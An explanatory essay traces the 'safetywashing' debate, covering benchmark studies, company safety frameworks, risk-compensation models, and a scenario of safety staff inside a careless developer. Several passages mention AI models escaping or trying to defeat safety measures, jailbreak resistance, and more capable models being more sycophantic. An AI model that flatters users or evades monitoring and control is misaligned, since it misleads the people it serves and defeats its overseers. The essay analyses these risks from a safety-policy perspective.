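# Safetywashing: whether cheap safety measures give cover to reckless AI developers

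## What the charge of safetywashing means, 2022 to 2024

Safetywashing means presenting a company, a product or a research project as safer, or as more useful for safety, than it is. The word is modelled on "greenwashing". People have mostly applied it to frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies do a good deal of safety work, and some of it is cheap enough that a developer who cared nothing about the danger might do it anyway. The charge raises the question of whether such work makes AI less dangerous or mainly helps a careless developer pass for a careful one.

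Much of the argument concerns safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. The framework from Elon Musk's xAI, for example, covers malicious use and loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks xAI to add persuasion and the automation of AI research, or to justify leaving them out. People who defend partial measures often appeal to harm reduction, which means making a risky activity less dangerous when one cannot stop it. Needle exchanges, for instance, prevent infections by supplying clean needles, whether or not anybody gives up drugs.

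### Scholl's post and the replies

The term spread among people worried about AI risk after a short post on the forum LessWrong in July 2022. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, starts with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. (A footnote admits that these figures come from a book hostile to the company, and that Scholl confirmed only that the preserve and the advertisements exist.)

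The next example is the sign in a hotel bathroom that discourages guests from having their towels washed. The biologist Jay Westerveld coined the older word, "greenwash", in a 1986 essay about hotels. Scholl guesses that the signs do slightly more good than harm, and that some of the people who post them sincerely care. But hotels might care less about wasted water if water were cheap, just as Chevron might care less about butterflies if environmental regulation cost it less.

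The post then turns to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. As the field attracts money and attention, more people stand to gain by passing off their projects as alignment work. Scholl's one example is a start-up that planned to train models to operate every API in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". An API is the interface through which one program controls another. Scholl understood the company to be reasoning that the product would gather feedback about people's preferences. The post does not name the company, but the description fits Adept, whose launch announcement in April 2022 promised a model that would use every software tool and API, though its wording is "practical path to general intelligence". Scholl had read only the start-up's website and was guessing that the project did harm.

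The post contains little else. It proposes a name so that people will notice a practice. It does not argue that modest safety work is harmful on balance, and it explicitly acknowledges that greenwashing often has real environmental benefits.

The term was useful partly because the people building AI and the people worried about it were so close. A month later, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022) asked listeners to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as two wings of one "fossil fuel community", attending the same parties. When the two kinds of work are that hard to tell apart, a project can be moved from one category to the other just by changing its description.

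Several replies to Scholl went further than the post. MathiasKB worried about people who earnestly care and wrongly come to believe they are helping. MathiasKB had left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee in the European Parliament, with only a strained account of how the work would lead to safe AI, and had met many others in the same position. Scholl agreed, and added that people talk themselves into capabilities work (making models more powerful) because a company's leaders give lip service to safety. Jimrandomh doubted that the start-up's pitch would fool a smart, attentive person, but thought it would cause trouble when somebody tried to get politicians or the public to put pressure on a company that already looked responsible.

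The word may be older than Scholl's post. One commenter, jacquesthibs, remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack, though Scholl had searched before posting and found little. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a later review that he had used the term at least every week or two over the past year.

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, replied by proposing a remedy he and a colleague had just published, a form called the X-Risk Sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's whole future). In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, because work meant to advance safety can backfire by making systems more powerful. Researchers who say their paper reduces existential risk would use the sheet to explain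 how and to give evidence that they are not just advancing capabilities.

A commenter called Bird Concept expected the sheets to make safetywashing worse. They recalled the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before running a study, and said most students slanted their answers to fit what they already planned to do. They argued that almost any AI paper has some remote connection to existential risk that could be written on a sheet. Their example was a paper Hendrycks had linked to, whose sheet justified work on automated forecasting on the grounds that it might help political leaders. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a forecasting platform and stopped because the work did not seem to matter for alignment.

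An employee of Hendrycks, posting as TW123, answered that without the sheet the same authors would still tell funders their paper helps with safety, and critics would have no written claim to attack. TW123 would require sheets only for papers that are presented as AI safety work or used to seek safety funding, which removes some of the pressure on everyone else to invent a connection to safety. Neither commenter had data. Who is right depends on whether funders and reviewers read and challenge the answers, and TW123 conceded that no form will help if they only check that it has been filled in.

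In January 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drafted before its author had seen Scholl's, gave a fuller account of the harm safetywashing does. It argued that terms lose their meaning, people take jobs at companies they would otherwise avoid, the public feels safer than it should, and companies already credited with being safe have less reason to become so. In the sharpest reply, a commenter agreed that companies will do this, since marketing is always cheaper than the thing marketed, but rejected the comparison with greenwashing. Anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, the commenter argued, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI company is going about safety the right way, so the word could be used to attack anyone with a different view of the problem. Researchers who find the arguments about human extinction weak, and who work instead on bias or faulty medical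 diagnosis, believe they are making AI safer but could still be accused of safetywashing. The post's author largely accepted the point but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming is as settled as the reply implied.

### Testing the tests

In July 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, published *Safetywashing*, a research paper with the same title as the LessWrong post. It offered a partial measure of safetywashing by examining safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. The paper uses the word more narrowly, to mean passing off gains in general capability as gains in safety. If a model scores better on a safety benchmark merely because it is more capable, its developer can announce progress on safety without having worked on it.

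To find out how often this could happen, Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering such things as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. The scores form a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test weighed more than another because of its units. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of the columns along which the models differ most. With those weights written as PC₁, the general score of model *i* is

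capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and the smallest Qwen model −7.56.

Next they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, adjusted the scores so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This measure compares the models' rank orders, and is 100% if the more capable model is always the safer one and −100% if the order is exactly reversed. As a guide to what counts as high, students' math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

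| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
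| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, predicted the scores about as well as capability did. More capable models did worse on some benchmarks because they were more sycophantic and knew more that a weapon-maker could use, so a rise in general capability did not mean a fall in overall risk.

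The choice of metric alone could decide the result. Calibration is a model's ability to know how likely it is to be right, and a common way to score it, the Brier score, is a sum of two parts:

Brier score = E[(P − C)²] + E[P(1 − P)]

Here C is the model's stated confidence, P is the share of answers given at that confidence that are correct, and E is the average. A lower score is better. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. The first part is zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a metric built from the first part alone.

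Ren and colleagues also found an example in practice, where Google DeepMind had reported one half of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety metric. In that half, the passage states the answer, and scores correlate with capability at 76.8%. It exists only as a comparison for the other half, in which the passage is ambiguous. They describe three sources of safetywashing, one of which is public relations. The other two, which don't require anyone to lie, are researchers who frame capabilities work as safety to win grants, and a habit of counting whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

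An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even when scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, but the developer cannot claim credit for having done something extra. Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities, and that developers claim better safety only when it has improved relative to general capabilities.

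The models in that paper are long obsolete, but later work has found similarly mixed results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, tracked reasoning more closely than bias. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they refuse harmless ones did measure something separate, and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

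Newer models show no single pattern either. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, found that stronger models generally behaved more safely, at least in runs with a clear verdict.

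Later studies support the 2023 objection that safety has no agreed measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and needed three separate scales to fit them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three tests of agent safety and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. The test of harmful tasks counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well on it by being incompetent. A developer that chooses its own benchmark can therefore often find one that makes its model look safe.

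### Four claims under one word

People who accuse a company of safetywashing may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. Scholl's definition covers only deception, but a company whose statements were all true could still be open to the other three charges.

- Deception: a company leads people to believe that it, or its product, is safer than it is. A developer might list a reading-comprehension score under the heading "safety".
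- False reassurance: regulators, staff or the public ask less of a company because its safety work makes it look careful. An engineer might join because the safety team is well known, and never ask how much computing power the team gets.
- Risk compensation: a company takes more risk because a safety measure has made the activity safer, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. A developer with a new monitoring system might let its AI agents into accounts it had kept closed to them.
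- A lowered standard for rules: lawmakers settle for what companies already do. A legislature that had been considering outside inspections might require only that each company publish a safety framework, which the companies had done before the law passed.

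## The dispute over company safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first company safety framework. Within weeks, people who agreed that advanced AI was dangerous were arguing over whether such policies would lead to strong regulation or give governments an excuse to settle for weak regulation. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, lawmakers in California and the European Union had written such frameworks into their rules, and one of the early critics had helped score all twelve.

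### How an if-then commitment works

The main component of a safety framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, certain protections will be in place or work will pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorts models into levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic meant a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

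The main protection required at level 3 is security. Anthropic promised that before training a level 3 model, it would have security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and states could do so only at significant expense.

Anthropic would test for the threshold every three months and each time a model's effective compute (its training compute, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger early, with a safety margin of about sixfold in effective compute. Because this margin was wider than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that passed one test should not cross the real threshold before the next.

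If a model triggered a test, training could continue as long as the security was ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume training once the security was in place, or once it had replaced an overly cautious test with a better one. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic could relax the policy's restrictions in two ways. Its board could amend the policy, provided it published the change first. The company could also loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. But it could not use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, because a footnote excluded them from the baseline.

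An if-then commitment does not bind a company on risks for which it has set no threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two releases from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 crossed the company's threshold for cyberattack ability, and OpenAI added safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to trigger, so any precautions the company took were its own choice.

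### Campos's critique

Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, had spent about ten months helping to write AI standards for European and international bodies when he published a long attack on RSPs in October 2023. His main complaint was that the policies left out the basic steps of risk management. Other dangerous industries begin by deciding how likely and how severe a harm they will accept. They then list everything that could go wrong, estimate each risk, reduce it until it falls below the accepted level, keep monitoring, and report to the people exposed. Campos thought RSPs skipped the first steps, began with a few capabilities to test for, and never established that a model that passed was safe enough.

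Anthropic wrote that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand, and doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below one in a thousand. American nuclear regulators, by comparison, require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. Campos conceded that the existing international standards for AI risk were also weak, but thought they were a better place to start.

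He also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", under which a company may race ahead because its rivals are worse. He argued that every company thinks it is one of the good ones, so the clause would cancel the commitment. He acknowledged that Anthropic's emergency exception was a weakened version of the clause. He was more worried that ARC Evals (now METR), an evaluation organisation that helped develop the idea of RSPs, was offering the clause to companies as an option.

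The rest of the critique is close to a charge of safetywashing. Campos argued that the term "responsible scaling" leads policymakers to assume that scaling is safe before anyone has tested whether it is. In his view, a company can adopt a weak policy and still benefit from the reputation of a general framework that could in theory be strict. Anyone who complains is told that this is only the first version, or that nobody can expect more from a voluntary measure. He asked for an example of an industry that had substantially tightened its own rules within five years. He could think of aviation, but that took decades and many crashes. He wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", with a statement at the top that they had not been shown to be sufficient and should not become public policy. Other critics also objected to the name. *Taking control* (2023) quotes the physicist Max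 Tegmark, who said it seemed to come from "the same lobbying firm that coined 'clean coal'".

Campos argued that if a level 3 system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the honest name is "catastrophic scaling". The 1% figure rests on weak evidence. He had asked some forecasters and safety researchers around him for the yearly chance that such a system causes human extinction, and heard several answers above 1%, up to 5%. He did not say how many people he asked, and he called for a proper study with an independently chosen panel. He also switched between "extinction" and "catastrophe". A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, while a 1% chance of the smallest event Anthropic counts as a catastrophe, a few thousand deaths, is a few dozen.

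If the extinction figure is even roughly right, the complaint about the name is hard to answer, and Paul Christiano, who developed the idea of RSPs with ARC Evals, largely accepted it. He wrote that it was reasonable to say that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible". But the complaint doesn't show that the policies do harm. Christiano guessed that a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold. A policy that cut a company's risk from 10% to 1% would do a great deal of good, even though the company would still be imposing an outrageous risk on everyone else.

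### The defence, and what each side expected

Three people close to the policies defended them that autumn, though none claimed that RSPs were enough. Christiano had advised on Anthropic's RSP and was promoting the idea to other developers. Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and was also trying to get companies to adopt RSPs. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, had helped draft its RSP.

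Christiano thought that even Anthropic's preliminary policy reduced risk, because it made the required protections urgent and raised the chance of a pause if they were late. He expected frameworks to make regulation easier by giving lawmakers practices to examine and improve, and by establishing that serious precautions could be necessary. He said he would have had "significant reservations" if he had expected them to make regulation harder. He also said he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on his impression of what policy experts believed.

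Karnofsky said that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately, which makes his position harder to dismiss as company loyalty. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if such AI arrived soon. Most people did not share his view, but he thought many who rejected an immediate pause could agree to one under stated conditions. Although he saw the danger that governments would simply copy the companies' policies into law, he argued that politicians would treat the industry's version as a minimum where voters wanted strict rules, and that even conditional pauses would be a gain where voters did not.

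Hubinger called RSPs "pauses done right". In his hopeful scenario, companies would make commitments, governments would turn them into binding rules, and developers would eventually have to stop unless they understood their models well enough to show that the models were safe. He thought governments were good at dealing with industries where most firms had accepted a standard and a few ignored it. He also expected companies to find it easier to promise restraint over future models than to give up present revenue.

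Campos expected nearly the reverse. Given companies' record, he did not think they would adopt ambitious policies without government intervention, and he predicted that they would lobby for the weak version. He expected policymakers to accept it because they could then believe they did not have to choose between safety and progress.

Someone replying to Campos pointed out that he had spent most of his post arguing that current RSPs were insufficient, which their supporters already believed. The disagreement was about how many chances governments would get to regulate AI before it became extremely dangerous. A weak first rule can be a step towards a strong one if governments will revisit AI many times, but it may use up a chance if they get only one or two. One commenter feared this would happen in Britain, where the government was preparing an AI summit and looking for something to announce.

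### SaferAI's scores

In December 2025 Lily Stelling, Campos and four colleagues at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores the frameworks of all twelve companies that had issued one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They checked each framework against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: finding risks, measuring them and deciding how much is acceptable, reducing them, and governing the whole process. They gave a written reason for each score, from 0% for something the company never mentions to 100% for the highest possible standard.

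| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
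| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row combines the highest score any company got on each criterion. A company that copied all of its peers' best practices would reach 54%, three times the median, which suggests that most companies could promise much more. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear plants have long used. In analysis, even the combined best is only 39%, possibly because nobody has good methods yet. Some of the best scores come from companies that don't build the most powerful models and so give up less by making strict promises.

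One criterion covers the pause at the heart of an if-then commitment. For full marks, a company must promise to stop development or deployment whenever it cannot show that a required protection is in place. It must also explain how it would stop in time and how it would withdraw a model already in use. Four companies got 50% and nobody got more:

- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but used weaker language about deployment.
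- OpenAI promised to halt development at its "critical" thresholds but did not address withdrawal.
- Meta promised to stop if protections failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Google DeepMind got 10% and Cohere 0%. xAI's "may" scored as high as Anthropic's promise, which is odd because the SaferAI study is supposed to mark down discretionary wording. This criterion makes up 20% of a group worth 65% of a dimension worth 25% of the total score, so it counts for 3.25%. Anthropic's 50% therefore contributed about 1.6 points to its overall 34%. Anthropic would have lost only those points if it had deleted the promise, as it did with its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

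The results support much of what Campos had said in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promises to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but Anthropic scored 7% on defining what level is acceptable. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk before release. However, the results are not independent confirmation, because the criteria come from a risk-management scheme that Campos and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2025. Companies were bound to do badly at the things he thought they were neglecting. The researchers published the passages behind each score, so sceptics can check the scoring.

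### Weaker promises and moving baselines

Two companies revised their frameworks while the SaferAI researchers were working. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that doubled the pace of AI research relative to 2020–2024, but changed this to AI that substantially accelerated research over "historical rates". It also replaced references to three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". The researchers allowed that such edits could reflect learning, or leave internal practice unchanged, but outsiders had no explanation to help them judge.

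A larger count suggests these were not isolated cases. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, and counting them all as strengthenings lowers the share to just under half. Where companies published accounts of their changes, those accounts did not identify 64% of the changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. They identified weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. AI models did much of the classification, and no one other than Zhu checked it independently.

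Even an unchanged framework can leave the company free to do as it likes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that frameworks share, but SaferAI found that most of the wording was along the lines of "may consider" or "as appropriate". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

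Several companies also measure their risk against their competitors'. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind added a similar allowance in 2025. The reasoning may be sound for each company alone, but if one developer drops its protections and a second follows, a third can cite both to justify doing the same. Anthropic had warned of this "race to the bottom" in its 2023 footnote. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, responds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful ones carry on.

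None of these scores measures conduct. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, despite having committed to share such results. A company with strong internal practices scores badly if its written framework is thin, and a company can score well for having a danger threshold even if that threshold is far too high. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Assessments that cover more than frameworks can rank companies differently, although the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also put Anthropic first. The December 2025 study appears to be SaferAI's latest rating, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy scored there.

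### From voluntary policy to law

Lawmakers took up the frameworks, as both sides had predicted. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, reassess it at least once a year and report each update within five business days. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

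Hubinger and Christiano can fairly say that this is what they hoped for. Anthropic could once have broken its promise without legal penalty, but that promise became the model for a legal duty, and the European code goes further by setting criteria that companies don't write themselves. Campos can answer that California largely lets each company write the rules it will be judged by. The fine for breaking those rules therefore gives developers a reason to make few and vague promises. The two sides disagree about what lawmakers would have passed if the frameworks had never existed, and neither can prove its case.

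Zhu found that companies left 60% of changes unidentified in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed after. That is too few revisions to draw conclusions about the law's effect. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53, with wording that closely follows the Californian statute. SaferAI scored the company's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive.

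## Cheap measures for careless developers, 2024 to 2026

While critics of safety frameworks mostly attacked weak promises, other writers asked whether honest, effective safety work always makes a catastrophe less likely. In May 2024 the economist Philip Trammell posted notes on the Effective Altruism Forum about risk compensation. The best-known example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell thought something similar might already have happened in AI. Training models on human feedback made them more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more powerful models than they otherwise would have.

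### When more safety means more risk

Trammell's model has a single developer. S is the amount of safety work, which outsiders supply, and C is how capable the developer's AI is and how widely it is deployed. The developer sees S and then chooses C. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer. Survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. Trammell set the chance of survival at e^(−C/S), so the developer maximises

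e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. If k is zero, the chance of survival stays at about 37% however much safety work anyone does, because the developer converts all of it into capability. If k is positive, meaning that people at the company would rather live without AI than be killed by it, extra safety work lowers the chance of survival once S exceeds k.

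A simpler formula shows the same pattern. If the chance of survival is 1 − C/S, the developer maximises (1 − C/S)(C + k) by choosing C = (S − k)/2. The chance of survival is then 1/2 + k/(2S), which falls as S rises. The table uses k = 1. Its last two columns show what happens if something limits the developer's choice.

| Safety work S | C chosen freely | Survival, C chosen freely | Survival, C at most 1.5 | Survival, C fixed at 0.5 |
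|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 3.5 | 56.3% | 81.3% | 93.8% |

When S doubles from 2 to 4, a developer free to choose C triples it from 0.5 to 1.5, and survival falls from 75% to 62.5%. The developer's own expected value rises from 1.125 to about 1.56, but people who share the danger and not the benefits are worse off. If rivals have already fixed C at 0.5, the same safety work raises survival from 75% to 87.5%.

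Trammell expected most real cases to look like the fourth column, where survival falls and then recovers. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so fewer planes would crash. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because flying recklessly would save passengers little more than a few minutes. By contrast, drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, can win a race by going slightly faster, and studies have found strong risk compensation among them.

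A complete backfire therefore typically happens only when the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe and fear of a catastrophe is keeping C far below the level the developer would otherwise choose.

The developer's beliefs about safety also matter. Suppose S is still 2, but the developer thinks it has risen to 4. It will choose C = 1.5, and the true chance of survival will be 25%. One commenter connected this to safetywashing, arguing that a measure can do net harm if people greatly overestimate how much it has reduced the risk and nobody corrects them. But in Trammell's own analysis, a mistaken developer may compensate more, less or just as much as a well-informed one, depending on how it misjudges the benefit of additional safety work.

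Another commenter doubted that AI companies were holding back. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work cannot tempt them to go faster. The commenter added that much safety research shows people how large the risk is, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead while others wait. Trammell largely agreed and edited the introduction to say that the size of the effect in AI was not obvious. He guessed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but that there was a good chance they would show more later, when a system might promise enormous benefits and carry a large risk. He also noted that safety measures in other fields usually help on balance, and that compensation takes time, so even a measure whose benefit eventually disappears can reduce risk for a while.

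Competition between AI companies can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. In 2022 Robert Trager and four colleagues wrote a working paper that modeled rival companies trading safety against performance, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web tool. In the model, if a breakthrough makes AI safer at every level of performance, each company can give up some of that safety for more performance, and has a reason to do so because its rivals might. But a company already at the "performance boundary", where further gains are prohibitively expensive, cannot make that trade.

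In the model, total risk can also end up higher than before the breakthrough, though Modeling Cooperation consider this highly unlikely in practice. It requires an improvement that works at all levels of performance and a particular mathematical rule for deciding who wins the race. They call both assumptions "quite restrictive", and partial compensation requires neither. The group concluded that small safety improvements may help most at companies that don't care about safety, because companies that do care have been holding back.

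### Ten people inside a careless company

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from powerful AI, took the careless company as his starting point. In January 2025 Shlegeris, in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), distinguished four levels of caution that an AI developer might have:

- In the "safety case" regime, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to defeat the safety measures.
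- A rushed reasonable developer takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to be careful.
- A rushed unreasonable developer is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In the "existential war" regime, the developer is at war and regards an AI takeover as no worse than defeat.

Shlegeris thought competition would probably keep developers from meeting the safety case regime's standard, and that too much planning assumed a responsible company with a comfortable lead. He asked what could be done at a rushed, unreasonable developer where ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended) and the leaders claim to take the danger seriously but don't. Such a developer might lead the field or be level with several others.

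The ten can collect evidence of risk, introduce safety measures, or do research towards a model that people could trust with more authority. They have some freedom because the company lets staff take the initiative, but they have little influence, and the company keeps them only because firing them would be more trouble than leaving them alone. Their measures must therefore use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagined them having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also require almost nothing from other staff, because the company will drop anything that makes somebody else's job harder. The team can build something as complicated as it likes if nobody outside the team has to deal with the complexity.

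This is a harm-reduction argument. It doesn't depend on the company acting responsibly or on the remaining risk being acceptable. Shlegeris believed ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, and wrote that "ten is much better than zero". He wanted outsiders to prepare research that such a team could use. He also thought that if a careless company were in the lead, more responsible companies should perhaps prioritize research the leader could adopt over making their own products safer.

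Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. Production systems are complicated and their builders work under many constraints. Even asking colleagues for information is a burden, and Shah expected information to flow badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. Another commenter agreed, saying that production systems usually barely work, so any change needs a benefit large enough to justify the risk of breaking something.

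Someone replied that Shah was generalising from Google, whose production systems are unusually complicated, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI used inside the company. Shah then allowed one exception, saying that the ten could monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact. He thought this would inconvenience some people but probably not many, especially if the company also learned something it wanted to know from the same analysis. This is a large concession, because Shlegeris expected the ten to work mostly on internal use, but it still leaves them with far fewer possible measures than his post implied.

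They also disagreed about how much computing power the team would get. Ten researchers out of about a thousand might expect 1%. A commenter had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure to 3%, because some of the team's projects would be obviously reasonable and easy to justify for other reasons. Shah estimated perhaps 0.3%, because he thought the team would not be doing the kind of research that needs the most computing power and the company would value its work less than other people's. Another sceptic pointed to OpenAI, which had promised its "superalignment" safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, and later withdrew the offer. Three per cent of a leading company's total would probably be more than OpenAI had promised. Shah did not think the tenfold gap mattered much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

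The choice of people may matter more. Several commenters doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much, and a defender of the scenario agreed that at least some would need unusual drive and political skill. The company might keep its departments from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most dangerous project into a small trusted group. If the ten found evidence of danger, the company might stop them from publishing it.

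### Whether to stay

A commenter who had advised people thinking of leaving AI companies said that few of those who left did so mainly in protest. Most had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. The commenter usually advised people to stay if their company had very few safety staff, but made an exception for Anthropic, where one more person would make less difference. Other commenters recalled about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left.

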